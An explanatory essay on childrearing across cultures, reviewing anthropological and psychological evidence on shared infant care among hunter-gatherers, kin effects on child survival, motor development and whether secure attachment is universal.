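# Childrearing Across Cultures: What Varies and What Every Child Seems to Need

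## What is being compared, and what would make a condition universal

Childrearing is everything people do to keep children alive and turn them into adults: feeding and carrying them, talking to them, correcting them, giving them work. People everywhere do it, but they differ on nearly every detail, including whether anyone talks to babies. Psychologists have mostly studied childrearing in wealthy Western countries. Anthropologists, who often live for a year or more in the community they describe, have spent about a century collecting accounts of it elsewhere. The two disciplines have argued for almost as long over which parts of childrearing children need.

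David Lancy, an American anthropologist who did fieldwork in Liberia and Papua New Guinea, takes one of the boldest positions in that argument. He told The Sun Magazine that his review of childrearing around the world made it "impossible to identify one best or 'normal' practice." He holds that children reach adult roles their communities find acceptable by many different routes. In the villages he describes, parents don't take part in their children's play, give few lessons, leave knives within reach and put toddlers in the care of older sisters. The children still grow up able to farm, hunt and run a household. Lancy calls the modern West a "neontocracy", a society that values its youngest members most, and considers it a recent oddity. He says most societies in history valued the old most.

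Lancy sometimes goes further and says that parents have far less effect than they think, citing studies of identical twins who grew up apart and turned out alike. That is a different and shakier claim, because such twins have mostly grown up in fairly similar homes in rich countries, and we can learn little from their likeness about homes as different as a Liberian farmhouse and a Utah suburb. Lancy also departs from it in the same interview, where he argues that parents who supervise and instruct too closely reduce their children's initiative. The claim worth testing is that children turn out well, by the standards of the place where they live, under a very wide range of treatment.

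### The societies and the evidence

Anthropologists usually sort societies by how people get their food. Hunter-gatherers, or foragers, live mostly on wild plants and animals. The best-known example is the !Kung of the Kalahari desert in southern Africa. Farmers and herders, such as the Gusii of Kenya and the Kpelle of Liberia, raise their own food. Some peoples do both, like the Tsimane of Bolivia, who forage and also plant crops. Anthropologists usually call any of these groups a small-scale society if its people live in communities of tens to a few thousand and know one another personally. The remaining societies are industrial, and most of psychology's research subjects come from a narrower group within them. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called this group WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?*, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

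These categories are rough. In his textbook *The Anthropology of Childhood*, Lancy notes that !Kung children go unusually long without having to find food, whereas on the island of Mer, in the Torres Strait, children barely past toddlerhood gather shellfish and other food from the shore. He therefore objects to treating foragers as a guide to the childhood humans evolved to have, as researchers long did with the !Kung as their model. Childhood also varies within industrial countries. Allerton (2020), in *Childhood*, describes research on urban Brazil, where rich parents and their servants pamper the children of the house, while the servants' own children do housework from the age of five or six and go out to earn wages by nine or ten.

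Most of what we know about small-scale societies comes from ethnography, the description of a community by someone who has lived in it for a long time, watching what people do and asking them why. Lancy also reads ethnographies for the moments when the writer was shocked, because they show where the writer's own assumptions about children didn't hold. The method has practical problems. For example, Kpelle parents did not keep track of their children's ages, so Lancy worked them out by asking where the family's garden had been in the year of the birth and counting forward. He also admits a larger problem, which is that ethnographers treat each culture as unique and seldom check their findings against one another's.

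To compare many societies at once, researchers code ethnographies, recording, for example, who usually looks after infants in each society. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, describes two samples drawn up for this purpose, the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 societies and a smaller one of 60. He notes that both leave out much of human diversity, and that neighbouring societies are not independent cases because they borrow from each other. Gaps in the ethnographies are also hard to interpret, since an ethnographer who never mentions lullabies may have heard none or may not have thought them worth writing down.

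Timed observation gets around some of this. An observer follows a child and notes at fixed intervals who is holding it or speaking to it, or records the day and counts afterwards. This replaces a claim like "mothers rarely talk to babies" with a number. Experiments give the researcher more control. In one that Lancy mentions, adults taught some children part of what a complicated toy could do and left others to explore it alone. The untaught children found every feature, while the taught children found only what they had been shown. But an experiment can be strange to the people in it. *Studying childhood learning across cultures* (Davis, Amir and colleagues, 2025) arranges the methods from those with rich context and little control to those with tight control and little context, and recommends using several together.

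### Why parents differ

In 1974 Robert LeVine, an anthropologist who began working with the Gusii in the 1950s, offered an explanation of why parents raise their children so differently if they all want them to do well. He proposed that parents everywhere have the same goals in the same order. They want the child first to survive in good health, then to be able to make a living as an adult, and then to have whatever else their culture prizes, such as piety, prestige, learning or self-fulfilment. When survival is in doubt, parents put most of their effort into it and postpone the later goals.

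LeVine's ordering helps explain many customs. Gusii mothers answered a baby's distress promptly but ignored its babbling and seldom spoke to it, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep the child alive rather than to make it talkative. American parents, who can nearly take survival for granted, start developing the child's intellect in infancy. The ordering isn't simply a matter of wealth, though. Several Polynesian societies put great effort into teaching young children the forms of speech proper to each rank, because a child who gets them wrong lowers the family's standing. Habits also change slowly when conditions improve. Lancy says that better healthcare alone changed rather little in village childrearing, and that the large changes came with income and with jobs that rewarded schooling. So LeVine's ordering may be better at explaining how a custom arose than at predicting what parents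 will do in the near future.

### Degrees of universality

In 2005, the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine distinguished several meanings of "universal" by treating a mental capacity as a tool. They asked whether people everywhere have the tool, use it for the same purpose, and use it equally readily.

Some childrearing tools are not universal in any sense. Reading a bedtime story, for example, depends on writing, which most peoples in history did not have.

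Norenzayan and Heine's weakest grade of universal is the existential universal, a capacity that exists everywhere but serves different ends. Deliberate teaching looks like one. !Kung boys learn to shoot by shooting, without lessons from adults. Yet Lancy used to show his students a film in which older !Kung men teach archery to a young man whose injury had kept him from learning to hunt, and the men find it hilarious. So they can teach, but ordinarily see no need to. The !Kung do deliberately teach sharing, and they start very early. The Polynesian lessons concern rank, and American mothers filmed while cooking with their children used the measuring cups to teach arithmetic.

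The next grade is the functional universal, a capacity that people use for the same purpose everywhere but to different degrees. Shame is a plausible case. Lancy thinks all children are born with some capacity for it and that adults can use it to keep a child's behaviour within bounds. Adults in much of Asia cultivate it, while those in the United States try to play it down.

The strongest grade, the accessibility universal, requires a trait to have the same use to the same degree in every society. Childrearing offers few secure examples. Mothers' response to a baby's cry of distress is a candidate, since even Gusii mothers, who ignored other sounds, responded to it. But researchers would have to time the responses in many societies and find them about equal before placing it in this grade, and a few ethnographers' impressions are not enough evidence for that.

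Norenzayan and Heine's grades concern how people use a capacity. Singh also classifies traits by how many societies show them: absolute universals occur in all known populations, near-universals in most, and statistical universals in more than some stated share. In his example, people sing lullabies across a great range of societies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost them, along with other complex traits, after their population shrank sharply several times. The Aché still seem to have the capacity to sing to babies and to be soothed by singing. Lullabies are therefore a near-universal practice, though the capacity for them may well be universal.

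### What a missing practice proves

Parents everywhere may do something that children don't need. A practice can be universal because it spread from one people to another, or because many peoples arrived at the same solution separately. Singh's example of spread is the domestic dog, which no one thinks children need.

Absence is better evidence, because if a community lacks a practice and its children still reach the outcome, the practice is not necessary for that outcome. One sound case is enough to refute a claim of necessity. LeVine called this use of ethnography the "anthropologist's veto", and Lancy uses it from the first pages of his textbook. One of his targets is the theory, associated with the psychologist Diana Baumrind, that "authoritarian" parents, who demand obedience and enforce it, produce children who are withdrawn, aggressive and short of empathy and initiative. Bofi farmers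 in Central Africa raise children this way. Hillary Fouts, who studied them, found that their children were the opposite of what the theory predicts on every count, and concluded that it might describe Americans but explained very little about the Bofi.

A counterexample from one society can disprove a universal claim only if the description of that society is accurate. In 1928, Margaret Mead used her study of Samoan girls to dispute the idea that adolescence is stormy everywhere, but Derek Freeman, who also worked in Samoa, later argued that she had got Samoa wrong. Even an accurate counterexample shows only that a practice isn't necessary, and the practice can still help children.

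Even an accurate report that a society lacks some practice may not show that children can do without what the practice provides, because something else may provide it. Lancy points out that few mothers in early nineteenth-century Paris nursed their own babies, and takes this as evidence against a mothering instinct. It also shows that babies' milk need not come from their own mothers, but not that they can do without breast milk, since the infants who lived did so largely on another woman's milk. Similarly, in any society where mothers rarely talk to or teach their children, older children may be doing both.

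A practice may also be scarce rather than absent, and a little may be enough. The most common word in these reports is "rarely", not "never". How scarce a practice looks depends partly on the definition. Davis and colleagues describe Michelle Kline's research among Yasawan islanders in Fiji. Teaching was rare when she defined it as the direct, active instruction of a Western classroom, but important when she looked for subtler acts in everyday dealings with children, and Yasawan adults agreed that it was important. Someone who used only the classroom definition would have wrongly counted the Yasawans as evidence against a universal need for teaching.

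The most serious trouble, to my mind the one that bears hardest on Lancy's own thesis, concerns the outcome.

Children turn out well "by the standards of the place", and those standards differ. One of Lancy's best young informants among the Kpelle was cheeky, bright, talkative and unguarded. These qualities would have pleased an American teacher, but his neighbours considered him a bad child and "un-Kpelle" because of them. So when Lancy says that both societies succeed in raising acceptable adults, they are succeeding at different things. He also reports "no evidence of widespread emotional crippling" from LeVine's Gusii research, but a society could meet that standard while many of its members were unhappy. And a count of competent adults leaves out the children who died, who are numerous in villages without modern medicine.

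### When babies walk

Walking is a good test of the rule because it is easy to observe. In parts of Africa, caregivers hold babies upright, prop them up to sit and make them step, believing that babies must be taught these skills. Hopi mothers in Arizona, by contrast, traditionally bound their infants to a cradleboard for most of the day in the early months.

Charles Super studied a Kipsigis farming community in Kenya in the 1970s and found that the babies sat and walked about a month earlier than American babies. They were not ahead in skills that nobody trained, such as crawling, which suggests that their lead came from practice rather than a general African precocity. Kenyan and American babies differ in many other ways, but a small American experiment also suggests that practice matters. In 1972 Philip Zelazo and colleagues reported that newborns whose parents exercised their stepping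 reflex every day for several weeks walked at around ten months, at least a month before the babies in the comparison groups. Being kept on a cradleboard seems to have mattered less. In 1940 Wayne and Marsena Dennis reported that Hopi infants who had been on the board and those whose mothers had given it up both walked at about fifteen months.

Stepping practice changes when children walk, but children can walk without it. The shift is small compared with the normal variation among healthy children. The World Health Organization followed children in five countries and put the normal window for first walking alone at roughly eight to eighteen months. Hopi mothers took their infants off the cradleboard for longer and longer stretches as they grew, so the babies had months of free movement before they walked. The Hopi comparison rules out the idea that babies need free limbs in the first months,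 but leaves open whether they need them at some point.

Researchers have since studied far more places, but seldom isolated the effect of a single practice. Silveira, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Influences on Typical Gross Motor Development in Early Childhood*, reviewed 166 publications and found culture consistently associated with how early and how well children move. But 133 of the studies looked at children at a single point in time, and 109 used geographic location as one of their measures of culture. Higher family income and status were also associated with more advanced movement, so a difference between two countries may be due as much to money as to how mothers hold their babies.

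Only 24 of the 166 publications explicitly defined "typical" development, and only one defined it by walking, stating that all healthy term infants walk by 18 months. If doctors classify children who are not walking by then as delayed, and researchers leave delayed children out of their samples, the statement becomes true partly by definition. The same can happen with "a competent adult," which is much harder to define than walking.

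## Who looks after infants: mothers, siblings, grandmothers and others

No infant can feed or protect itself, so every child who survives has had a carer. Anthropologists disagree about how much of that care must come from the mother. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, held that an infant needs a warm and unbroken bond with its mother to develop normally. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, an American anthropologist and primatologist, pointed out in a 2005 chapter that Bowlby was writing when researchers knew little about childrearing among hunter-gatherers. He relied on clinical cases and on studies of chimpanzees, gorillas, baboons and rhesus macaques. In all of these species the mother carries her baby everywhere and is its only carer.

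### Why human mothers need help

Hrdy and many other anthropologists think humans are cooperative breeders, meaning that mothers depend on others in the group to help raise their young. Human children grow slowly and rely on other people for food for many years after weaning, whereas young chimpanzees mostly feed themselves once weaned. Yet women have babies closer together than other apes do. Sear and Mace (2008), in *Who keeps children alive?*, give the usual gap between births as about three years in populations without contraception, compared with four or five for chimpanzees and about eight for orangutans. A woman may therefore have a newborn, a toddler and a six-year-old to provide for at once. She usually has to gather, farm or fetch water as well, and carrying a baby slows her down.

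Other people help the mother, either by minding the baby while she works or by bringing food. Older children and grandmothers are well placed to do this, since they have no babies of their own and give up little by helping. In *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women*, Jang, Janmaat and colleagues (2022) found that nursing mothers among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo rainforest, got more food on foraging trips when very young girls came along and watched the infants. Among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, children with older female relatives in the band are better nourished.

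This evidence makes it hard to believe that ancestral mothers typically raised several small children alone. It does not show that helpers caused the short birth intervals, because women may have started having babies faster for some other reason and then needed the help.

### Who is near the baby

Weisner, Gallimore and colleagues (1977), in *My Brother's Keeper*, used ethnographies to find out how often children look after other children. They drew on codes for 186 societies, and mothers remained the main carer after infancy in only a minority of them. Child carers were common. Their work was a recognised job in some places and a casual arrangement in others, and some were much more indulgent than others. The codes don't show how much of the day a child spent looking after a baby.

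Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel (2024), in *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, observed 18 children under five for twelve hours each and recorded who touched them, stayed near them, interacted with them and answered their crying. People other than the mother provided 40–50% of the care on every measure. Many of the children had more than ten carers, and a few had more than 20. According to a University of Cambridge statement that Archaeology (2023) summarised, the researchers inferred that infants in ancient hunter-gatherer groups probably had about nine hours a day of attentive care and physical contact, from some 15 people.

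Although each child had many carers, a few people did most of the helping. The camps had many potential carers for each small child, so several of a child's helpers typically gave most of their caring effort to that child.

Sensors allow larger samples. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (Chaudhary, Page and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2014 study in which everyone in three BaYaka camps and six Agta camps wore a small radio device for five to nine days. The Agta fish and forage on the coast of the Philippines. Each device sent a signal every two minutes, and any other device within three metres stored it. The researchers could then work out who had been close to each of 49 children under four between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m.

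Among both the Agta and the BaYaka, siblings, other young people and unrelated campmates accounted for the largest shares of time spent near a child, apart from the mother. The shares of fathers and grandmothers differed most between the two peoples. Some of the difference between helpers reflects who lived in the camp. A child often had more than 20 unrelated campmates, so their combined share could be large even if each one was rarely near. Nine of the 30 Agta children had their maternal grandmother in camp, compared with 11 of the 19 BaYaka children.

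The devices can't distinguish a girl watching a toddler from a girl sitting beside one, and they don't record who brings food. But their data raise a problem for the label "cooperative breeder". Zoologists usually reserve it for species in which adults that could have young help others instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of mammals. In these camps, adults who could have had children but hadn't took little part in care, while parents with children of their own took a substantial part. That is more like communal breeding, where mothers pool the care of their young. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that neither term fits hunter-gatherers. This seems right, though it's mostly a point about classification and doesn't change a mother's need for help with three small children.

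Fathers' share of child care also varies widely elsewhere. According to figures the anthropologist Karen Kramer compiled in 2010, fathers do about 1% of it among the Alyawarre of Australia and nearly 16% among the Aka, another BaYaka people.

Some of the reported variation in who holds infants may come from differences in how researchers studied them. The !Kung of southern Africa have long been the standard example of close mothering, and the forest peoples of central Africa the standard example of shared care, but different teams studied them in different ways. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to both kinds of society. It compared 17 children of the !Xun, a Namibian people similar to the !Kung, with 23 children of the Baka of Cameroon, recording every 30 seconds who was holding the child. Over 500 hours,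 !Xun mothers held their children in 16% of the intervals and Baka mothers in 17%. Other people held the !Xun children in 9% of the intervals and the Baka children in 15%. Unmarried young people did about the same amount of holding in both places, so most of the extra holding among the Baka must have come from adults.

The Baka share more of the care, but Baka mothers hold their children no less than mothers in the other group do. A child's age mattered far more than which group the child belonged to. By the time children were about two and a half, mothers in both groups held them around 1% of the time, and by almost five the children spent about 60% of their day in groups of other children with no adult taking part.

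The comparison has weaknesses that most of this research shares. The !Xun observations come from August 2004, while the Baka ones run from February to July 2023. Foragers do different work in different seasons, which changes who is free to hold a baby. The !Xun had also settled by then and grew millet, so they can't represent nomads. And 17 children from one village are closer to one case than to 17 as evidence of how a whole people raises its infants.

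### Who answers when the baby cries

Who responds to an infant's crying is a better test of who looks after it than who holds it, because it shows who acts when the infant needs something. In the 1970s Melvin Konner reported that !Kung infants spent most of their time in contact with their mothers, nursed several times an hour and cried little. In *Who Responds to Crying?*, Kruger and Konner (2010) used his field records from 1969 to 1975 to find out who responded when infants cried. Konner had watched each baby in 15-minute sessions, noting what happened in every five-second block. In 58.5 hours, 29 infants cried 177 times, mostly for ten seconds or less.

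Someone responded to 88% of the crying bouts. The mother responded alone to 46%, other people responded without her to 28%, and she and others responded together to 14%. The helpers were mostly women and girls, while fathers gave 17% of the responses that came from people other than the mother. Mothers responded every time a baby cried for 30 seconds or longer, and someone joined them half the time, but there were only about ten bouts of this length.

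The choice of sessions also affects the mother's share. Konner began a session only when she was within ten feet, which may make her look more available than she was. But he left out the hours when she carried the baby in a sling while gathering, and she did most of the responding then. These biases work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. Still, a mother was completely alone with her baby in only two of the 15-minute sessions. Kruger and Konner suspect that having other people around helps make !Kung mothers so responsive.

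Other people can together provide much of an infant's care without any one of them providing as much as the mother. Among the Efe of the Congo forest, people other than the mother account for about half of an infant's social and physical contact, and other women nurse most babies at times, but no single helper comes close to the mother. The same is true of the !Kung and the Aka. In every hunter-gatherer society where researchers have measured infant care closely, someone is near the baby almost all day, and the mother is usually the leading carer in the first year, partly because she nurses. These findings don't settle whether babies with so many carers form secure attachments.

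Prompt responses to crying also recur across cultures, but not to the same degree everywhere. Barry Hewlett and colleagues compared Aka infants of three to four months with those of the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm. The Ngandu babies fussed or cried more than twice as much, and their carers were three times as likely not to respond at all. A Euro-American group fell in between. People in all three groups answer crying babies, but the Ngandu leave more crying unanswered, which counts against treating the response as a universal of the strongest grade. The comparison does not show that this harms Ngandu children.

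### Which relatives keep children alive

Counting who holds a baby doesn't show whether the help makes a difference to the baby. Sear and Mace reviewed research on 45 populations, most of them farming communities with little or no modern medicine, to see whether children were more likely to survive when a given relative was alive or present.

| Relative | Populations studied | Linked to better child survival |
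|---|---|---|
| Mother | 28 | 28 |
| Older siblings | 6 | 5 |
| Mother's mother | 13 | 9 |
| Father's mother | 17 | 9 |
| Father | 22 | 7 |
| Father's father | 12 | 3 |
| Mother's father | 12 | 2 |

A mother's death was most dangerous to her child early on. In nineteenth-century Sweden, only 1.6% of children whose mothers died giving birth to them survived. The danger fell quickly after weaning, and in five studies the effect on survival disappeared after the age of two. Two-year-olds can't look after themselves, so someone else must have taken over their care.

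A father's death seemed to have surprisingly little effect on children's survival. Even among the 15 studies that made some attempt to control for other causes, eight found no link. One Dutch study found more deaths among children who had lost their fathers, but only in the month afterwards, which suggests that the same infection killed both father and child.

Fathers may contribute in ways these studies miss. Ten of the 22 studies looked only at children under five, who depend heavily on milk and close care. Fathers may matter more later, by teaching skills or arranging marriages. Other men can also replace a father more easily than anyone can replace a nursing mother. In the part of the Gambia where Sear and Mace worked, about 40% of widows married their dead husband's brother.

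Evidence from two South American peoples suggests that a father's effect on his children's survival does not depend only on the food and care he gives them. Hiwi fathers bring meat to their own families and help look after the children, but their deaths had no measurable effect on the children's survival. Among the Ache, men share meat widely and do little child care, yet children who lost their fathers were more likely to die. Ache men sometimes killed orphans, so an Ache father may have kept his children alive mainly by protecting them from other men.

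Having more relatives around does not always improve a child's chances of survival. The mother's mother was linked to lower child survival in one population, and the father's mother in two. Rebecca Sear's *Kin and Child Survival in Rural Malawi* (2008) examines a farming community where women live close to their own mothers and sisters, which ought to make shared care easier. Yet child mortality appeared to be higher when a maternal grandmother or aunt was present, especially for girls and in households where women owned the land. Competition over land is one plausible reason.

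In every population where researchers examined several relatives besides the mother, at least one was linked to better child survival. Sear and Mace, whose review reports this, take it as evidence that kin help is universal. The finding is impressive but a little weaker than it sounds, because a study that tests five relatives has five chances to find a benefit by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a spurious benefit, nearly a quarter of such studies would find at least one (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Chance can't explain a result in every study, but it makes the evidence for any particular relative look stronger than it is. Families also share houses, food and germs, so a living grandmother may be a sign of a healthy household and not the cause of one. Few of the populations were hunter-gatherers, so the review is better evidence about farmers than about human origins.

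The Center for Global Development describes a study in rural Kenya, where girls do much of the child care. Lia Fernald, Heather Knauer and their co-authors looked at young children who had exactly one older school-aged child at home. Those with a sister scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on tests of development than those with a brother. The difference is small, but parents don't choose whether an older child is a girl or a boy, so it is fairly good evidence that having an older sister caused the higher scores.

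### Did shared care make humans good at reading people?

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), Hrdy extended the argument to the evolution of infants' minds. A baby chimpanzee that never leaves its mother's body has little need to wonder where she is or how she feels. A human infant who spent hours in other people's arms had to keep track of who was nearby and willing to help, and to get their attention by looking, smiling and babbling. Infants who did this better got more food and holding, and more of them survived. Hrdy argues that this favoured infants with a strong interest in other people's minds. She thinks our ancestors became emotionally much like us before they had large brains or language.

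Studies of other primates give her some support. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues tested whether individuals of 15 species, including humans, would move food within reach of their companions when they could get none themselves. The amount of care that infants received from animals other than the mother was by far the best predictor of this generosity. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys that share infant care, were much more generous than chimpanzees.

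But giving food is different from understanding minds, and chimpanzees do better than marmosets on many tests of social understanding. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reviewed the evidence in 2015 and found little reason to think that cooperative breeding makes animals cleverer. Hrdy replies that apes already had some ability to understand other minds and marmosets did not, so shared care had more to build on in our lineage. That may be true, but it leaves only one lineage, ours, on which to test the full claim.

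Hrdy's hypothesis faces other objections. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared children with apes, traces much the same abilities to adults who had to forage together or go hungry. Infants might then show these abilities early even though evolution favoured them because adults needed them. The BaYaka evidence also seems to weaken Hrdy's case, because a child has less need to win anyone over if several people already devote most of their caring to that child. Her hypothesis could still hold if ancestral camps had fewer helpers to spare, but fossils don't show who cared for infants.

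A more direct test would be to check whether the babies who smile and babble most get more care than others in the same camp, and whether more of them survive. The researchers in the BaYaka, Agta and !Kung camps measured what the carers did, but not how much the babies did to attract them.

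## Whether secure attachment is universal

A BaYaka infant may have more than ten carers, and it isn't obvious that such a child forms a secure attachment to any of them. Bowlby argued that evolution gave infants a need to bond with one or more particular people and to stay close to them when frightened, because infants who did so were more likely to survive. Mary Ainsworth, the psychologist who made his theory testable, watched mothers and babies in Uganda in the 1950s and later in Baltimore. In both places, one-year-olds stayed near their carers, especially when alarmed, and used them as a base for exploring. Researchers call the bond secure when an infant explores freely with the carer nearby, goes to the carer when distressed and is readily comforted.

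The theory makes four claims that people often run together:

- Infants everywhere become attached to at least one carer.
- Secure attachment is the commonest kind.
- Sensitive care makes infants secure.
- Secure infants grow into more competent children.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, if most infants in a society were insecurely attached and their carers rarely responded to their signals, secure attachment would not be the most common pattern there, but the case would support the claim that sensitive care produces security.

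### The Strange Situation

Nearly all the comparisons between countries use a laboratory procedure that Ainsworth designed for infants of about a year old. The Dutch psychologist Marinus van IJzendoorn (1990), in *Developments in Cross-Cultural Research on Attachment*, describes its eight phases:

1. A researcher shows the carer and infant into an unfamiliar playroom and gives the carer instructions.
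2. The carer and infant are alone together.
3. A stranger comes in.
4. The carer leaves the infant with the stranger.
5. The carer returns and the stranger goes.
6. The carer leaves again, and the infant is alone.
7. The stranger returns.
8. The carer returns.

Each phase after the first lasts about three minutes, but the researcher should end a separation early if the infant becomes very upset. Coders then score the video for how the infant behaves when the carer comes back. The result depends on whether the carer's return settles the infant, not on crying, because a secure infant may howl during the separation. Avoidant infants show little distress and turn or look away from the returning carer. Resistant infants both seek contact and fight it, and are hard to calm. In the 1980s researchers added a fourth category, disorganized, for infants whose behaviour follows no coherent pattern, such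 as those who freeze or approach the carer with their heads turned away. Each category describes the infant's relationship with a particular carer, so an infant can be secure with one carer and not with another.

The procedure relies on the assumptions that a strange room, an unknown person and the carer's absence are stressful enough to make any infant want the carer, and that the carer's return is enough to relieve a secure infant. If the infant is barely troubled, or far too upset, observers can learn little about the relationship from the reunion.

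### What the large samples show

*Cross-cultural Patterns of Attachment* (van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg, 1988) pooled 1,990 classifications of infants' attachment to their mothers, from 32 samples in eight countries. Secure attachment was the most common classification in every sample but one. Some samples resembled those from other countries more than those from their own, and the variation within countries was nearly 1.5 times the variation between them.

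That ratio compares totals, although researchers have often cited it as evidence that culture matters little. The 32 samples from eight countries allow 24 independent comparisons within countries and only seven between them. When each total is divided by its number of comparisons, the average difference between countries is about 2.4 times the average difference within them. About 70% of the variation within countries also came from the 18 American samples, which ranged from professional families to very poor ones and included one sample with maltreated infants. The figures are therefore evidence that hardship affects attachment, and they are compatible with a substantial effect of culture too.

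The sample was also mostly American (1,230 of the 1,990 infants), and the only Chinese group came from families living in the United States. Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg themselves said researchers needed data from Africa, South America and the socialist countries of eastern Europe.

A much larger count, *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), by Sheri Madigan and colleagues, covers 285 studies, 20,720 pairs of infants and parents and more than 20 countries. It gives this distribution:

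| Classification | Share of infants |
|---|---|
| Secure | 51.6% |
| Disorganized | 23.5% |
| Avoidant | 14.7% |
| Resistant | 10.2% |

The secure share looks much lower than the roughly 70% that Ainsworth found among American infants, but much of the difference comes from the addition of a fourth category, disorganized attachment. Among infants not classified as disorganized, 67% were secure. Infants were as likely to be secure with their fathers as with their mothers. Avoidant and disorganized attachment were more common among infants exposed to poverty and similar risks, and disorganized attachment was more common among maltreated infants. The distribution in North America differed from those in other regions, particularly Asia, South America and the Middle East, including Israel.

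Coders in different countries seem to apply the same rules. In *Cross-Cultural Consistency of Coding the Strange Situation*, Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg (1990) used formulas based on Ainsworth's data to reclassify 442 infants in six countries from their scores. The formulas mostly reproduced the original classifications, though they did worse for infants over 20 months. Careless coding is therefore unlikely to explain the national differences. But even if coders in Sapporo and Baltimore agree on what an infant did, the behaviour may not mean the same thing in both places.

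None of these counts can settle what happens in societies that researchers have never sampled. Van IJzendoorn points out that with some 1,300 cultures in the world, no one could establish a universal by testing them one at a time. Adding infants from the same sorts of places doesn't help much. Twenty thousand procedures give a precise estimate for the places where psychologists work, and in most of those places parents look after infants in separate households. Extending the result to a forest camp requires a reason to think that the camp's way of caring for infants makes no difference, which is the point in dispute.

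### Germany, Japan and the kibbutz

Three samples stood out in the early research. In Bielefeld, northern Germany, about half the infants were avoidant. In Sapporo, Japan, none were avoidant and unusually many were resistant. Resistant infants were also common in Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where trained carers looked after children in groups.

Researchers proposed a cultural explanation for each result. Some suggested that northern German parents expect independence early and teach their infants not to run to them. Japanese infants are almost never apart from their mothers, so the separations frighten them more. Kibbutz infants rarely meet strangers.

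Other samples from Germany and Japan weaken the explanations offered for those countries. In Berlin, 31 of 40 infants were secure and seven avoidant. The Berlin and Regensburg samples resembled those from the rest of western Europe. The same research team, the Grossmanns, tested both Regensburg and Bielefeld, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain why Bielefeld's results differed. Northern Germany may have been different, but one sample isn't enough to establish that. In Tokyo, 24 of 36 infants were secure, five avoidant and seven resistant.

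The Sapporo result may be due mainly to long separations. In the United States, separations seldom last the full three minutes because testers stop them when infants become upset, but van IJzendoorn thinks some testers elsewhere followed the guidelines too strictly. When Keiko Takahashi classified Japanese infants from the first half of the procedure alone, she got a fairly ordinary distribution of attachment types. Separations of the same length can be more stressful for some infants than for others, so researchers have to adjust the procedure to keep the stress comparable.

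The kibbutz result has held up best. In some kibbutzim, infants slept in a children's house away from their parents, with watchwomen responsible for many children at once. In 1994, Avi Sagi and colleagues compared 48 kibbutz infants who had similar group care during the day but slept in different places. Of those who slept at home, 80% were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept in the children's house. The infants were not randomly assigned, but differences in country or daytime care are unlikely to explain the gap.

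The infants who slept at home also spent their days with other carers, and most of them were secure, so sharing care among several people was not enough to make infants insecure. The more likely cause of insecurity is that a child who woke frightened in the children's house had to wait for a near-stranger who was looking after many others.

### Infants with several carers

Aka infants may have around 20 carers in a day, but the anthropologists Courtney Meehan and Sean Hawks found that they directed attachment behaviour, such as reaching for someone or following them, towards only about six people besides their mothers. According to Mesman, Minter and colleagues (2017), in *Universality Without Uniformity*, Meehan and Hawks also found that mothers and other carers, including children, responded to distress about equally fast and soothed it equally well. Meehan and Hawks observed daily life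 and did not use the Strange Situation, so their findings show that Aka infants have several attachments but not what proportion are secure.

Researchers have classified infants' attachment in two African farming peoples. In 1986 Rosanne Kermoian and Herbert Leiderman adapted the procedure for the Gusii, testing 26 infants with their mothers and with the people, often older children, who looked after them during the day. About 61% were secure with their mothers and 54% with the other carers. The result is striking because LeVine uses Gusii mothers as his example of mothers who ignore babbling and seldom speak to their babies. In 2001 Mary True and colleagues reported that 67% of infants among the Dogon of Mali were secure, 25% disorganized, 8% resistant and none avoidant. Both samples are small, but neither supports the idea that security is limited to the Western middle class.

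The Nso, who farm in Cameroon, are a harder case. Nso mothers value calm infants who go easily to other people, and they discourage crying. The psychologist Hiltrud Otto watched one-year-olds while an unfamiliar woman approached them and picked them up, and many stayed calm, with blank faces. A coder trained on American infants might classify them as avoidantly attached. Otto and Heidi Keller, a psychologist who has long worked with the Nso, think the infants have learned from their families to trust many people and keep their feelings to themselves.

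That is plausible, but a blank face can also hide distress. In 1993 Gottfried Spangler and Klaus Grossmann found that the hearts of avoidant German infants sped up during separation, even though the infants looked untroubled. So neither the Nso infants' calm nor their lack of a warm greeting establishes whether they were secure. In *Taking Culture Seriously* (2017), Morelli, Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the attachments children develop are locally determined and that researchers should start from ethnography. This is sound advice for the Nso, since an observer has to know how a distressed Nso infant behaves before judging whether one is comforted.

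### Whether sensitive care produces security

Ainsworth defined sensitive responsiveness as noticing an infant's signals, reading them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately. Large-scale evidence supports the claim that this makes infants secure, but the link is modest. Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 22,914 pairs of carers and children and found a correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and security. If half of carers were sensitive and half of infants were secure, that correlation would mean that about 62% of infants with sensitive carers were secure, compared with about 38% of the others. Other influences must matter a good deal, though errors in measuring sensitivity and security probably make the link look weaker than it is.

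In trials, programmes that made parents more sensitive also made their infants more secure, so at least part of the link between sensitivity and security is causal. Some of the correlation could also arise because easy babies are both pleasant to respond to and quick to settle.

Outside the West the evidence is thin. *Maternal Responsiveness to Infant Distress* (Vreden, Atim and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of the studies in a recent meta-analysis of sensitive care and attachment included samples from Africa or South America. Mesman and colleagues cite studies that found the same link between sensitive care and attachment in urban samples from Colombia, South Africa, South Korea and Japan, and in both urban and rural Mexico. Among the Dogon, the link was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

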